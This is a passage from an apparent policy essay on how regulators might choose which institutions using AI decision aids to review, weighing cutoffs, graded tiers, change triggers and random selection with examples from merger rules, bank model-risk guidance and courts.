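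Even a clear numerical threshold can lead to a dispute about what to count. The Commission found that Zalando, an online fashion shop, had more than 83 million monthly users, well above the threshold of 45 million. Zalando sells both its own goods and those of other sellers, and it argued that only 30 million users were exposed to the other sellers' part of the site, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge* (2025). The EU's General Court rejected the challenge. Hospitals could have the same argument about a cutoff for coverage, since a ward's coverage depends on what counts as using a score.

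American merger guidelines combine the level of market concentration with the change in it. Since 2023, the federal competition agencies have presumed that a merger between competitors is illegal if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. The agencies had used the same thresholds in their joint guidelines of 1992, but raised them to 200 and 2,500 in 2010. The Congressional Research Service (2024) connects the stricter levels set in 2023 to the agencies' greater attention to market structure.

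Suppose six suppliers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 5% and 5% of a market, and the one with 15% buys one with 5%. The index rises by 150 points, from 2,200 to 2,350. The agencies would presume this merger illegal under the 2023 guidelines but not under the 2010 guidelines, although its effect on customers would be the same either way. In February 2025 a new chairman of the FTC, one of the two agencies, kept the 2023 guidelines, partly because frequent rewriting is expensive and damages the agencies' credibility. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the 2023 guidelines were still shaping merger reviews.

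All of these cutoffs, much like speed limits, look like reasonable judgments rather than estimates of where harm begins. A threshold for AI review could also start as a judgment, provided that regulators can revise it and that crossing it only leads to a closer look.

### Four ways to choose whom to review

The next table applies four designs to invented institutions. The indicator is the share of planted AI errors that staff miss, so a higher figure is worse. The court's judges volunteered for the test, which used practice files because planting errors in live cases could harm defendants.

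| | Hospital | Lender | Employer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed last year | 15% | 65% | 48% | 20% |
| Errors missed this year | 35% | 65% | 52% | 20% |
| Single cutoff: review above 50% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Graded tiers: short review from 25%, full review above 50% | Short review | Full review | Full review | No |
| Change: review after a rise of at least 10 points | Yes | No | No | No |
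| Random selection: one in ten each year | 10% chance | 10% chance | 10% chance | 10% chance |

A single cutoff is the easiest rule to explain, and it correctly flags the lender for review. It does not flag the hospital, even though staff there miss more than twice as many errors as a year ago. It also flags the employer on weak evidence. If recruiters there missed 26 of 50 planted errors, the confidence interval for their miss rate runs from about 37% to 66%. An institution near the cutoff also has a strong incentive to improve its figure by any means available, as some large banks do with their year-end accounts.

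Graded tiers make a mistaken classification less serious. The hospital gets a short review, perhaps a week's check of its alerts and staffing, which is much less of a burden than an unnecessary full review. But more tiers also put more institutions close to a boundary, which leads to more arguments about which side they are on.

Triggering review when the share of missed errors changes is the only design that would make reviewing the hospital urgent. If the hospital planted 200 errors each year, a rise from 15% to 35% missed is far too large to be chance. But this design would never trigger a review of the lender, whose staff have always been bad at catching errors. It would also miss a hospital that got worse by five points a year for six years, unless the regulator compared each year with a fixed starting point.

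Changes are also harder to measure than levels, because both years' figures contain sampling error. Suppose recruiters miss half of all errors every year, and their employer tests them on 50 errors each year. There is still an 18% chance that they will appear at least ten percentage points worse in the second year. Some changes can be observed without sampling, so a regulator could require a review when an institution changes its supplier, starts using a model for a new purpose or cuts the number of people who check a model's output.

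Random selection needs no indicator, so institutions can't avoid review by manipulating one. But it may miss the worst institutions for years. If the chance of selection is one in ten each year, the lender has a 59% chance of going five years without a review.

Unlike the other designs, random reviews provide an estimate of how often undetected failures occur. If reviewers examine 100 randomly chosen hospitals and find failures at 12, the estimate is 12%, with an interval of about 6% to 20%. That interval is too wide to tell whether the true rate is above 8%, the point at which a review is worth its cost. If they find failures at 36 of 300, the interval is about 8.5% to 16%, and the case for reviewing hospitals of that type is fairly strong. At $200,000 each, 300 reviews would cost $60 million, so a government might want to start with a cheaper kind of review.

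A government with little data should probably begin with random selection, because it has no good basis yet to choose a cutoff. It could add reviews after major changes, and later use tiers to set the depth of each review. Hiring would need a somewhat different approach, because if a regulator draws employers at random from tax records, many won't use AI to screen anyone and others will hire too few people for a useful test. The regulator would often do better to review the company that supplies the hiring software, then test recruiters at a sample of its customers.

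### Bank guidance on credit models

American banks already have a graded approach to models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced their main 2011 guidance on model risk with SR 26-2, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

Under SR 26-2, a bank decides how much attention a model needs by judging its "materiality", which depends on the model's purpose and its exposure. Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions, and one measure of it is the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. For a model the bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More important models need more rigorous validation, normally before first use. Staff compare predictions with what borrowers actually did,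 then keep monitoring for deterioration. Exposure roughly combines coverage and influence, so the guidance already scales the effort by a kind of dependence.

If the lender in the table were a large bank, this process could well reveal a flaw in its credit model, but probably not that its loan officers miss 65% of planted errors. The guidance covers the model's performance and encourages users to understand its limits, but includes no test of whether users catch the model's mistakes.

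The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they rely heavily on complex models, but size otherwise serves as a rough measure of risk. A $2 billion online bank could let a model decide every application, while a $40 billion bank uses one only for borderline cases. The guidance is also not enforceable, so supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

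The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional model that scores an applicant, but not a language model that summarizes the applicant's file for a loan officer. Banks are still supposed to choose suitable controls for these tools themselves. The regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

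SR 26-2 is a good example of how to match the depth of a review to a model's importance, but the Federal Reserve and the other regulators define model risk by its "adverse financial consequences". A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses a little profit, while the borrower may lose a house. A review meant to protect applicants would have to include their losses too.

### Courts and the Iudex threshold

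Albert and Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, propose a different threshold, which an AI system crosses when it makes judgments that go beyond its initial programming and that its creators didn't intend. *Iudex* is Latin for "judge", but the threshold isn't specific to courts, and it isn't numerical.

Albert and Brown point out that the law usually assigns responsibility by asking what someone intended or could have foreseen. A machine has no intentions, and its creator can't foresee every judgment of a system that keeps learning. Making creators pay for all the harm it causes would discourage useful inventions. They would therefore ban the most dangerous uses, regulate the rest according to risk, and require human oversight by people who can apply laws and social norms. For decisions that someone can reverse, such as refusing credit, people could review a sample afterward. An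 AI weapon would need human approval before it fired. They think a right to challenge decisions isn't enough, partly because some of the people harmed can't use it.

The proposal for reviewing samples is sensible, but the threshold would be a poor trigger for reviewing courts because it is based on the software itself, not on how much an institution depends on it. The Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk tool, applies a fixed public formula, so it never crosses the threshold even if a judge follows every recommendation. A language model might cross it even if the judge never opens the summary it writes.

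It is also hard to tell when a system has crossed the threshold. On a broad reading, nearly all machine-learning models have, because they all follow patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. On a narrow reading, only systems that keep changing after release have crossed it. A court could measure something close to the narrow version by running the same 200 closed files through its software every three months. A noticeable change in the outputs would be a reason for a new review.

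Any review of a court also has to respect judicial independence, the principle that judges decide cases without pressure from the government or anyone else. A cutoff based on how often judges agree with the software would violate it. A judge close to the cutoff would have a reason to reject the next recommendation, and a defendant might go to jail as a result. Random selection avoids that pressure, as long as a government ministry doesn't run the reviews.

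A reviewer from inside the court system may be too close to the judges, while one from outside may threaten their independence. A council of judges could appoint university researchers for a fixed term and give them closed files with the judges' names removed. The researchers would check the software's accuracy and report how well volunteers did on practice files. They would have no power over individual rulings, which the parties can already appeal. If a court has only one or two judges, the researchers would need to combine its results with those of other courts to keep the judges anonymous.
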